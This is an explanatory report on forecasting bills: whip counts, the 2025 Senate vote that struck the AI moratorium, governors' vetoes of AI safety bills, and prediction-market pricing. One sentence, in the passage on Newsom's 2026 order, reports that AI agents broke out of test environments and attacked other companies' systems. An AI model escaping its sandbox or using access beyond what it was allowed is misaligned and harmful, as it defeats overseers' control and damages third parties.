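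Evans's method also makes the counts look less accurate than they were. When a member's answer changed from one list to the next, he recorded the answer closest to "undecided". A member who moved from "undecided" to "leaning yes" the day before the vote therefore still appears as undecided, although the leaders knew about the change by the time of the vote.

Across 561 counts, each additional supporter counted was associated with about 0.64 more votes on the floor, holding the size of the majority party constant. If a count is 20 below the usual level, we would therefore expect about 13 fewer votes than usual. The shortfall may be smaller on the floor because leaders work harder when a count is low, or because the early answers are noisy.

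Of 1,027 questions with a clear outcome, the leaders won 74% without major concessions and another 7% after major changes. They withdrew 6% and lost 13%. (Evans writes that about 39% fell short of a clear win, but the figures in his table add up to 26%.) Leaders rarely count votes when the result is certain, so these rates apply to contested questions, not to floor votes in general.

Undecided members are concentrated near the center. On 55 bills that passed in 1997–2002 without major changes after the count, 23% of Republicans in the tenth of the House just left of its median were undecided. The share was 18% in the tenth just right of the median and between 9% and 11% further right. An ideal-point model's predictions are also least certain for these members.

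Evans's book *The Whips* (2018) extends the evidence to nearly 1,500 leadership polls in both chambers. According to the review in Washington Monthly, Evans argues that members' objectives, more than their ideology, explain how whips build coalitions. Forecasters can test their methods on Evans's published archive, *Whip Counts*, which has more than 650 counts and nearly 150,000 individual positions.

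### Separating preferences from pressure

A roll call reflects both what members want and pressure from their leaders. In *Unbundling Polarization*, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2018) use House whip counts from 1977 to 1986 to separate the two. They treat the whip count as members' positions before leaders apply pressure and the roll call as their positions afterward.

In one model of party whipping, whips can shift a member's position only a limited distance. Suppose members to the left of 0.3 favor a bill, and whips can shift a member by at most 0.2. The whips can then win over an opponent at 0.4 but not one at 0.6. The number of members who switch between the count and the vote shows how far whips can shift a member.

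Canen and colleagues attribute about 40% of the polarization in House voting to party pressure, a share that rose from 34% in 1979–80 to 44% in 1985–86. They put the true distance between the two parties' medians at about 60% of the distance in DW-NOMINATE scores. Forecasts of a free vote that rely on those scores may therefore exaggerate the party split, although nobody knows whether the 1980s figure still holds.

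The results depend on members answering the whips honestly. The model assumes there are so many members that no single answer can affect the outcome, so nobody has a reason to lie. Evans adds that members deal with their leaders repeatedly and that leaders know their districts well. He also argues that a member who will oppose a bill unless she gets a concession isn't lying when she says so, because that is her position. These arguments are good for a House of 435 but weaker when four senators can decide the outcome, because each of them can gain a lot by holding out.

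Canen and colleagues also estimate how many issues never reach a roll call. Of every 100 issues the majority could take up, 86 go straight to a floor vote and seven are never pursued. Leaders count votes on the other seven, then drop two of those without a floor vote.

### Building a count from public evidence

Journalists and advocates estimate the count from public statements, letters and past votes. They don't hear the private answers that whips get, and they can't make members reply. But they can cover both parties, whereas a party's whips seldom approach the other side directly. On trade bills, five or ten outside groups may each canvass the whole House.

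An outsider can build a count in six steps:

1. List every member who can vote, the exact question and the number of votes needed.
2. Record the strongest evidence of each member's position, with its date.
3. Convert the evidence into a probability.
4. Mark members who are likely to move together, such as those waiting for the president.
5. Find the pivotal members and spend most of the research time on them.
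6. Update when the evidence changes, and keep the old versions for scoring later.

For a vote to remove a provision that the party's leaders support, a first attempt at the third step might look like this:

| Evidence about a member of the leaders' party | Chance of voting to remove it |
|---|---|
| Sponsors the amendment to remove it | 98% |
| Has promised to vote for removal | 95% |
| Opposes the provision but has made no promise about a vote | 75% |
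| Has expressed concern | 25% |
| Has made a deal to support a revised version | 10% |
| Has said nothing | 1% |

These numbers are guesses, and a forecaster should replace them with observed frequencies after enough votes. The gap between the second and third rows matters because a legislator can dislike a provision without voting to remove it from a bill the president wants.

Silence is the hardest evidence to code. A silent member usually follows the party, but may be waiting to see who wins or may never have heard of the provision, so silence doesn't imply neutrality or a 50% chance of voting either way. Public statements can mislead too, as when a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" category after NOTUS contacted them.

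Members also hide their positions. In the 1960s some southern Democrats, especially Texans, gave their own whips totals without names, such as three yes and four undecided. The former Speaker Jim Wright told Evans that they wanted to avoid President Johnson's personal lobbying. Others exaggerate their opposition to get something in return. A forecaster needs to ask what such a member wants and whether the bill's supporters can give it to her.

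A scheduled vote usually suggests that leaders expect to win it. This doesn't hold in a "vote-a-rama", the marathon session on a Senate budget bill in which senators can force votes on as many amendments as they like. The Senate voted on the AI moratorium during one.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The House passed its budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws along with President Trump's plans on taxes and immigration. Two Republicans voted no, according to *Stop State AI Regulation Ban in the "One Big Beautiful Bill" Act* (2025), published by the campaign site 5 Calls.

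That vote is almost no evidence of support for the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes and said two weeks later that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill and would have voted no. If she had, and no other vote had changed, the bill would have failed 214 to 215. A whip count on final passage would have recorded her as a yes, because the whips would have asked how she planned to vote on the bill, not whether she supported the moratorium.

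In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the provision to fit the rules for budget bills. Under his version, states that wanted a share of a $500 million AI fund would have to stop regulating AI. Critics warned that the text might also put $42 billion in broadband grants at risk, which gave rural-state Republicans a new reason to object.

Republicans had 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would be enough to make 51. A 50–50 tie would leave it in place unless Vice President JD Vance voted for removal. Vance had said he could "go both ways" on the moratorium, according to Axios' *Where the dividing lines fall on the state AI pause* (2025).

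A week before the vote, Axios named two Republican senators who opposed the moratorium, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn. In hindsight, the most informative part of Blackburn's statement was that she was willing to work with Cruz. On 27 June The Texas Tribune (2025) added Rand Paul and Ron Johnson to the opponents and reported that most Democrats were also opposed. Paul said he would vote for an amendment to remove the moratorium, and Hawley had vowed to get it removed from the bill. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported that John Cornyn, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had concerns.

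On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium, with exemptions for child safety and for the use of people's names and likenesses. Blackburn hoped the deal would also help her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* The next morning, the moratorium seemed to have the votes. Transformer's editor wrote that day that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight, and later admitted that he had misjudged this one.

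The deal lasted about a day. Tina Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, followed its collapse hour by hour on Monday 30 June:

- By 2 p.m. a lobbyist had heard that Blackburn would offer an amendment to remove the moratorium, and no longer knew where the votes were.
- Around 6 p.m. the podcaster Steve Bannon announced that she had left the deal, while a Republican aide told reporters that she was still in.
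- At 8 p.m. she confirmed that she was out, and at 9 p.m. she filed her amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell.
- Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, then signed on, which appeared to settle the matter.
- Lobbyists expected a statement from Trump at 1 a.m. that would give Republicans cover to support the moratorium, but it never came.

The Senate voted at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

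Bannon took credit for changing Blackburn's mind, but her office disputed this. A simpler explanation is that the deal's text didn't do what she wanted. On Sunday night the legal research group LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not protect the state laws she cared about, and advocates sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. The new text also exempted laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A forecaster who read the text closely therefore had reason to doubt the deal before Blackburn left it.

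Nguyen describes the Senate as unofficially tied 50–50 after Blackburn's reversal, with Hawley and Paul as the other two rebels. This count leaves out Johnson, whose vote would have made 51 against the provision. NBC News' *'Big, beautiful bill' passes Senate without AI-law moratorium* also lists Jerry Moran among the Republicans who had said they opposed it. The people counting that night may have doubted that Johnson and Moran would vote against their leaders, or may have overlooked them.

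### Reconstructing the count

Applying the probabilities in the coding table to this evidence gives a forecast for each date. The calculation assumes that all 47 Democrats will vote for removal and that the Republicans decide independently.

| Time before the vote | Main Republican evidence | Expected votes for removal | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | Hawley and Blackburn opposed | 49 | 6% |
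| Four days | Paul and Johnson also opposed, three others concerned | 52 | 83% |
| A day | Blackburn has a deal with Cruz | 51 | 63% |
| An hour | Blackburn and Collins sponsor the amendment | 53 | 99% |

The 6% chance of removal in the first row is much too low. It assumes that each of the 51 Republicans whom Axios did not name as opponents had a 1% chance of voting for removal. At 5% each, the chance of removal would be 60%. When most members have not taken a position, the forecast depends largely on the chance assigned to each of them. A week before the vote, few senators had taken a position and the text was still changing, so 1% was too low. Vance did not expect the provision to make it into the final bill.

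A day before the vote, the main question was whether other Republicans would follow Blackburn. The 63% assumes that her deal changed nobody's mind but her own. If the deal had also satisfied the three concerned senators and everyone who was silent, removal would have needed all four of Hawley, Paul, Johnson and Blackburn, with a chance of about 7%. A forecaster who thought the two cases equally likely would have said 35%. Hindsight may have affected these figures, but their range shows how uncertain the result still was when many people thought the fight was over.

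The 99% probability given an hour before the vote was only for the amendment passing. Opponents of the moratorium worried that the majority leader, John Thune, would restore it in a "wraparound" amendment, a package of the majority's priorities that often passes on a party-line vote. The forecast probability that the moratorium would not become law should therefore have been a little lower than 99%.

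### Why the vote was 99 to 1

The count an hour before the vote would have predicted about 53 votes to remove the moratorium, but 99 senators voted to remove it. The other 46 or so had little reason to stay on the losing side. Mark Beall, who lobbied on the issue for the AI Policy Network, told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". By then, voting to keep the moratorium could no longer save it but could still anger governors, children's safety groups and Bannon's audience. Trump had never taken a specific public position on it, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), so senators couldn't say they were voting to keep it in support of the president.

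Cruz also voted to remove his own provision. He had suggested a voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a roll call, as Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). A voice vote would have left no record of individual positions, so no data set would include the 99 to 1 result. Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to a report by The Hill quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

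The one vote to keep the moratorium is also hard to interpret. It came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the broader budget bill, as PBS noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, and had just announced his retirement. He had less to fear from the party's voters than his colleagues did, so he may have been the only supporter of the moratorium who was free to vote for it.

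Blackburn's opinion piece, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, presented the result as a rare case of unanimous support. The vote is stronger evidence that the moratorium had already lost than that 99 senators opposed it. By November 2025, according to UnHerd (2025), the Trump administration and tech lobbyists were trying to put the moratorium into a defense bill. A forecaster who counted all 99 votes as real opposition would have expected that attempt to find almost no support in the Senate. A more realistic starting point is the count from an hour before the vote, when about five Republicans openly opposed the moratorium, three had concerns and 45 had not taken a clear public position against it.

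## Predicting whether the governor or president will sign

A whip count covers only the legislature. The governor or president then decides alone, often for different reasons from the legislators', and there is no roll call to model. Four frontier-safety bills have reached a governor. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and Illinois's SB 315 became law.

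Forecasters can treat a governor's veto as final, although two-thirds of each chamber could override it. California legislators last overrode a veto in 1979, according to CalMatters (2024). SB 1047 won 30 of 40 votes in the California Senate, enough for an override, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of two-thirds. In New York, the Senate majority no longer holds two-thirds of the seats, according to Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025).

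### How often governors and presidents use the veto

The table uses counts from Micheli (2025), in *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?*

| California governor | Party | Bills received | Share vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Wilson | Republican | 11,282 | 16.8% |
| Gray Davis | Democrat | 6,242 | 17.6% |
| Arnold Schwarzenegger | Republican | 7,472 | 26.5% |
| Jerry Brown (2011–18) | Democrat | 8,030 | 13.7% |
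| Gavin Newsom (2019–25) | Democrat | 6,641 | 14.0% |

Democrats controlled the legislature for nearly all of this period, so the two Republicans faced divided government. Schwarzenegger vetoed almost twice as large a share of bills as Brown, but Wilson vetoed slightly less than Davis. The governor's own habits seem to matter at least as much as party. Over 42 years the average was 17.4%, with a range from about 1% to 35%, according to Micheli's *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (2025)

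Governor Hochul vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that New York legislators passed in 2025 (16%) and negotiated amendments to another 88, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). About 60 of the vetoed bills had passed unanimously, so a lopsided vote does little to protect a bill from a veto.

Cost to the state is the most common veto reason that doesn't apply to AI safety bills, which put most of their costs on companies. Hochul cited a lack of money in about half of her vetoes, and CalMatters found that Newsom used nearly the same sentence about "significant fiscal pressures" to veto four bills by one senator. Excluding the cost vetoes, Hochul vetoed about 8% of all 856 bills. Her veto rate for inexpensive bills must be somewhat higher, because the 856 include expensive ones.

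Passing late in the session raises a bill's estimated chance of a veto. Newsom vetoed about 18% of the bills he acted on after the 2024 session ended. Subtracting those vetoes from Micheli's total for the year leaves only about six among the 200 or so earlier bills, or 3%. The rush may not be the cause, since legislators may leave their most disputed bills until last. SB 1047 passed in the final days of the session, so 18% is a better starting point for it than the full-year rate of 16%.

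Presidents veto far less often. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each vetoed 12 bills in eight years, Donald Trump vetoed ten in his first term, and Joe Biden vetoed 13. Congress sent each of them at least several hundred bills, so each vetoed about 2% or less. Most of Trump's and Biden's vetoes were of resolutions that the Senate can pass by simple majority, such as those cancelling a regulation. Presidents almost never vetoed bills that had received 60 votes in the Senate.

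### Why a low veto rate can hide a strong veto

Sponsors who expect a veto usually soften the bill or drop it, so the bills that reach a governor are not a random sample of what legislators wanted to pass.

Suppose a strict bill is worth 100 points to its sponsors, a mild one is worth 60, and no law is worth nothing. The governor will certainly sign the mild version. The sponsors do better on average with the strict version only if its chance of signature is above 60%. With 40 such bills, the result might be:

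| Chance that the governor signs the strict version | Number of bills | Version the sponsors send | Expected vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | Mild | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | Mild | 0 |
| 70% | 10 | Strict | 3 |
| 90% | 10 | Strict | 1 |

The governor vetoes four of 40 bills, or 10%. If the sponsors had sent him the strict version every time, he would have vetoed 16, or 40%. The 10% rate is also wrong for both kinds of bill that reach him, because the mild ones have no risk of a veto and the strict ones have a 20% risk. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the sponsors have already given the governor what he wanted.

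In this example, vetoes happen only because sponsors cannot be sure what the governor will do. In practice, sponsors may also send a bill they expect the governor to veto, so that he is blamed for its failure. The political scientist Charles Cameron found in *Veto Bargaining* (2000) that presidents are much more likely to veto important bills than minor ones when the other party controls Congress, and that Congress often responds with a milder version.

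### SB 1047: 15% or 50%?

Before Newsom decided on SB 1047, a participant in an online forum asked why people put the chance of a veto at about 50% when governors veto only about 15% of bills. Others replied that SB 1047 differed from most bills. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had publicly opposed it, which was very unusual for a state bill by a fellow Democrat. Seven Assembly Democrats had voted no and others had avoided the vote. Newsom was also thought to want the presidency, which gave him more reason than state legislators to care about national donors and party leaders. One participant guessed 60% and another 80%.

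Much of the technology industry, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Anthropic's chief executive had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which was well short of campaigning for it. The clearest signal came twelve days before the veto, when Newsom said at a business conference that he worried about the bill's chilling effect on the industry. Forecasters still at 15% should have revised their estimates then.

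Raising the estimated chance of a veto from 15% to 50% requires evidence that is nearly six times as common among bills that governors veto as among bills that they sign, because a 15% chance is odds of about 0.18 to 1 and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1.

A governor who signs most bills may still veto a large share of those that draw heavy opposition. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed 189 bills in 2024 and signed 1,017. Suppose 30% of the vetoed bills and 5% of the signed ones had drawn heavy opposition. That would be about 57 vetoed bills and 51 signed ones, so a heavily opposed bill would have had a 53% chance of a veto. If the share among signed bills were 10%, the chance would have been 36%. Nobody has counted these bills, so the actual chance is unknown.

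The signals also overlap. Pelosi's statement, the industry's lobbying and the missing Democratic votes may all reflect the same pressure. If each independently tripled the odds of a veto, together they would raise a 15% chance to 83%, but if they amount to a single signal, the chance would rise only to 35%.

Newsom's veto was only modest evidence for the higher estimates of the chance of a veto. Someone who had found 15% and 50% equally believable beforehand should afterwards have been 77% confident in the higher figure.

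### Stated reasons and the signing of SB 53

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he promised to work with legislators on another approach.

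Wiener replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill. If the governor's office really had said so little, that was a sign that he might not sign the bill, because a governor who intends to sign a major bill has good reason to ask for changes first.

Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 was a poor guide to what he would sign next. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 computing operations and, like SB 1047, applies regardless of where a company uses its model. But its duties are much lighter, with no audit requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Winshell attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025). Newsom's objection to strict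 standards may have been the decisive one.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for recommendations, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow their June 2025 report. That made it hard for Newsom to argue that the bill wasn't informed by evidence. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before the signing. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead, which is weaker opposition than asking for a veto.

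Newsom's veto rate fell from 15.7% to 13.4% in 2025, contrary to a popular theory that he would veto more bills as he turned toward national politics and a more moderate image. An article in LAist had raised that possibility. The theory could still be right about a few famous bills, since the overall rate mostly reflects obscure ones.

A governor's position can also change within two years. In September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to recommend rules on outside safety evaluators and a "kill switch", after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Parts of that order came from the bill he had vetoed. The same month he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system for approving and registering AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing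 laws* (2026) lists OpenAI among the supporters and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, among the opponents. Opposition from one trade group is therefore weak evidence of a veto, especially when a leading developer supports the bill.

Newsom acted on his last 1,160 bills in 2026, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026), and California will have a new governor in January 2027. For bills that reach the new governor, the 17.4% average veto rate is a better starting estimate than Newsom's 14%, and what the new governor said during the campaign matters much more than Newsom's views on kill switches.

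### The RAISE Act and the 58–1 vote

Besides signing and vetoing, New York governors can negotiate chapter amendments, as Hochul did with about 10% of bills in 2025. A forecast for New York should give separate probabilities that the governor will sign the bill as passed, sign it with chapter amendments, or veto it.

The calendar also differs in New York, where Governor Hochul has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill after it is formally delivered to her (City & State New York, 2025). The decision on the RAISE Act took six months, but the delay was weak evidence about the outcome because the two sides were negotiating for part of that time.

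Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State reported that talks seemed to stall because she treated her first offer, the near-copy of SB 53, as her best one. She then conceded several points. The deal dropped the yearly outside audit and the special protections for whistleblowers, and it uses revenue instead of spending on computing to determine which companies are covered. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, a provision California's law lacks. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes pressure from the technology industry behind the changes. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result, according to the encyclopedia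 entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

A forecaster who looks up the RAISE Act will also find a 58–1 vote in the New York State Senate on "transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models", next to the date 27 March 2026. That vote was on S. 8828, the amendment that completed the deal. The bill text on the New York State Senate website repeals the article that the original RAISE Act created and replaces it with the negotiated version. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows the Assembly passing the bill and returning it to the Senate on 11 March, so the senators had already voted by then.

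The vote is nearly useless as a measure of support for AI safety rules. Hochul had already signed the stricter text, so a "yes" made the law weaker, and the one "no" could have come from someone who wanted it stronger or from someone who wanted no law at all. The 58 who voted "yes" may have been keeping a promise to her. If they had broken it, the stricter version would have remained law, but they would have had to negotiate the next budget with a governor they had just betrayed.

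### How little three cases allow

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties as passed | Shutdown ability, outside audits | Published safety plans, incident reports | Ban on releasing unsafe models, outside audits |
| Governor's role | Little input before passage, by Wiener's account | Commissioned the report behind it | Demanded a rewrite after passage |
| Leading developers | OpenAI against, Anthropic mildly for | Anthropic for, OpenAI wanted changes | OpenAI and Anthropic for the rewritten law |
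| Result | Veto | Signature | Signature with a rewrite |

All three cases in the table fit the explanation that governors sign AI safety bills once the strictest duties are gone, but they also fit several other explanations. With one veto in three, the 95% confidence interval for the veto rate runs from about 1% to 91%. Adding Illinois's SB 315 makes it one veto in four, which lowers the top of the range only to 81%. Both ranges assume that the cases are independent, and they are not. Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the first veto, and Hochul used SB 53 as her model for the RAISE Act.

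The three cases should therefore change the general veto rate only a little. If a forecaster gives the 15% rate the weight of ten comparable bills, adding these three cases, one of them a veto, raises it to 19%. If the rate gets the weight of two bills, it rises to 26%. Most of the adjustment for a particular bill has to come from that bill's circumstances.

In California, a 35% to 50% chance of a veto seems defensible for a strict bill that the leading developers oppose and the governor's office has not tried to change. For a bill that the governor's office helped to shape and at least one leading developer supports, 5% to 10% is more reasonable. In New York, much of the veto probability for a strict bill should go to "signature with a rewrite" instead. Hochul has also been moving toward more regulation. She said in September 2026 that the state could require a kill switch (Spangler 2026,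 *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November she signed a ban on AI chatbot toys and promised more (Wilson 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

### What the president would sign

Presidents announce their positions more formally than governors do. When a bill is close to a floor vote, the White House budget office often publishes a Statement of Administration Policy. An administration that objects to the bill may write, in roughly increasing order of strength, that it opposes the bill, that the president's advisers would recommend a veto, or that the president would veto it. The last is the strongest warning because backing down would make the president's next threat less believable.

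The share of veto threats that presidents carry out understates the threats' effect. Suppose a president threatens to veto 100 bills. Congress drops or changes 90 of them and passes the other ten unchanged, and the president vetoes eight of those ten. Only 8% of the threats ended in a veto, but a bill that arrived unchanged had an 80% chance of being vetoed.

A president may veto even a must-pass bill. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense authorization, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for their users' posts. Congress overrode the veto, the only time it did so in his first term.

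The best evidence of whether Trump would sign an AI bill is what he has ordered and asked for. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them, except those on child safety. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for preemption. Trump would be unlikely to veto a bill that did little more than grant that request.

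The order is much weaker evidence about a bill that combines preemption with safety duties. A president puts only what he likes in an order, but he has to accept or reject a bill as a whole. Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown in AI development as a "conspiracy", Kuang reported, but he might accept testing or incident reports in exchange for a single national standard. The FRONTIER Act's original text offers roughly that trade. Lori Trahan's version removes most of his gain because it lets stricter state laws survive.

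Suppose a forecaster thinks Trump has a 90% chance of signing the first version and a 50% chance of signing the second, and that a bill reaching him has a 60% chance of being the first. The chance that he signs is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. But 50% is probably too low for a bill that has reached his desk, because under the 60-vote rule it would have needed some Republican senators' votes, and few of them would want to vote for a bill he had promised to veto. If Trump comes out against a safety bill, that should therefore mostly lower the estimated chance that it passes the Senate.

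## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

A prediction market gives a single probability that a bill will make it all the way from committee to signature. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the bill becomes law by a set date and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives the bill a 30% chance expects the contract to pay 30 cents on average, so she expects to profit by buying it for less or selling it for more. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance, and a price of 30 cents then serves as a probability of 30%.

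Under a standard assumption about how people treat risk, a prediction market's price equals the average of traders' probability estimates, weighted by money. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed this, according to Maresca (2026) in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* For example, if traders with $900 between them give a bill a 10% chance of passing and traders with $100 give it 60%, the price is 15 cents. Charles Manski showed that under other assumptions, the price only indicates a range in which the average belief lies.

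People trade with real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange with named accounts, while Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Manifold is similar but uses play money. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site pools these forecasts and scores each user against the outcome. Users can enter a forecast of 1% without tying up money, which avoids the distortions that doing so causes in markets, but they also have less reason to correct one another's mistakes.

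### What distorts a price

**Fees** matter least. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), Kalshi charges 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, rounded up, where p is the price in dollars. The fee is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and 0.27 cents on a 4-cent one.

A distant deadline distorts prices more. To bet against a bill at 4 cents, a trader pays 96 cents for a contract that returns $1 if the bill fails. If the bill's true chance is 2%, she expects to earn about 2% on her money. With a year to wait, she would earn more in a savings account that pays 4%, so she doesn't bet. People who overrate the bill can bet on it for only 4 cents a contract. Low prices therefore tend to stay too high, and by the same logic high prices tend to stay too low.

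The size of this effect is uncertain. Maresca cites Lionel Page and Robert Clemen's study of 1,787 markets, which found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. In Maresca's own simulation, which used language models as traders, moving the deadline from four days to two years added a bias of only 0.72 points, and paying interest on open positions removed about 83% of the accuracy loss. Kalshi began paying such interest in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so the older estimates may be too high for today's prices. But simulated traders may be more rational than real ones, so the simulation may understate the bias.

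*Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) describes a problem with prices near zero or one, where one side of the bet has almost nothing to gain and the other gets a cheap long shot. Struct's list of the last trades on Polymarket's SB 1047 contract shows that someone spent about $500 on 500 "no" contracts at 99.9 cents each, for a profit of 50 cents.

For AI bills, the worst problem is usually thin trading. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 contracts on risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in total volume, or about $1.3 million each. By mid-May 2026, Polymarket's contract on a federal AI safety law had drawn $98,173. Its price once fell from 30 cents to 23 on a day with $151.51 of trading, according to Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket's contracts. Polymarket's *Which bills will become law in 2026* listed a contract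 on licensing AI chip exports at 42% on 14 May. A day later the contract stood at 23%, but nobody had ever traded it, so the change can't have come from a bet.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, points out that well-informed traders need other people to lose money to them. Sports and elections attract plenty of casual bettors, but an obscure bill attracts few, so traders gain little by studying it. Some traders also have motives other than profit. A participant in the forum discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* called his Manifold position on SB 1047 largely "an emotional hedge", a bet that would console him if the bill's outcome disappointed him.

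When a market has **ambiguous rules**, part of its price may reflect how traders expect the platform to interpret the question. For bill contracts, Kalshi relies on the Library of Congress, while Polymarket sends disputes to a vote by holders of a digital token, according to Prediction Hunt's *Which bills will become law in 2026?* and Orrery. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that Polymarket put a $59 million question to such a vote in December 2025 because traders couldn't agree whether its own US platform had launched.

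**Insiders** make prices more accurate at other traders' expense. KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor's Race?* (2026) describes a US soldier whom prosecutors charged with using classified information about the capture of Venezuela's leader to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket. The insiders on a bill are legislative leaders, governors and their staff. The Senate banned its members and staff from prediction markets in 2026, so private whip counts are less likely to affect market prices for federal bills.

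### Correcting a 4-cent price

Suppose a Kalshi contract pays $1 if a bill becomes law by 31 December, and it trades at 4 cents. A trader who buys "no" for 96 cents pays a 0.27-cent fee and, if the platform pays no interest, gives up the 4% a year she could earn elsewhere until the deadline. Buying "no" is profitable on average only if the bill's chance of becoming law is low enough for the expected gain to cover both costs. The same calculation for "yes" gives the chance above which buying "yes" is profitable.

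| Time left | Buying "no" pays if the chance is below | Buying "yes" pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| 26 days | 3.5% | 4.3% |

Nobody gains by trading when the chance of passage is between the two figures. A 4-cent price in late January is therefore compatible with almost any chance up to 4.4%. By early December, costs alone can't explain much of a gap between the price and the chance of passage.

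Past prices suggest a larger correction. Le fitted a formula that turns a price p into a corrected probability:

p* = σ(a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)))

Here σ is the logistic function, a shifts every probability up or down, and b pushes probabilities away from 50% if it is above 1. For political contracts on Kalshi with a week to a month left, b was 1.83. If a is zero, the formula multiplies the log-odds of a 4-cent price, −3.18, by 1.83 to get −5.82, which is a probability of 0.3%.

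This estimate is probably too low. Le left out trades below 5 cents, so applying the formula at 4 cents extends it beyond its data, and b comes from political contracts of all kinds. Setting b to 1.3 gives 1.6%. A forecaster who trusts neither extreme might settle on 1% or 2%, then check the bill's status. A bill still in its first committee in early December should get a lower probability, unless a must-pass bill now includes its text.

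Forecasting a 4% chance of passage instead of 1% barely changes the Brier score for a single bill. But across 50 such bills a year, 4% means expecting two laws a year, while 1% means expecting one every two years.

### How accurate are prices on legislation?

The best available figures are for politics as a whole, which includes elections and appointments. There is no comparable figure for legislation alone.

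Le's study is the most detailed. It covers trades up to the end of 2025, including those in 6,609 political contracts on Kalshi, whose prices had a Brier score of 0.119. About 40% of these contracts paid out, and giving each a 40% chance would have scored about 0.24, so the prices roughly halved the error. But this score includes trades made hours before the result. A market on bills also has less room to improve on the base rate, because the enactment rate is far below 40%.

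Political prices were also worse calibrated than those in any other field Le examined, because they were too close to 50%. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before its deadline had about an 83% chance of paying out. The same pattern appeared on Polymarket. On Kalshi, the bias toward 50% was larger in political trades of more than 100 contracts than in small ones.

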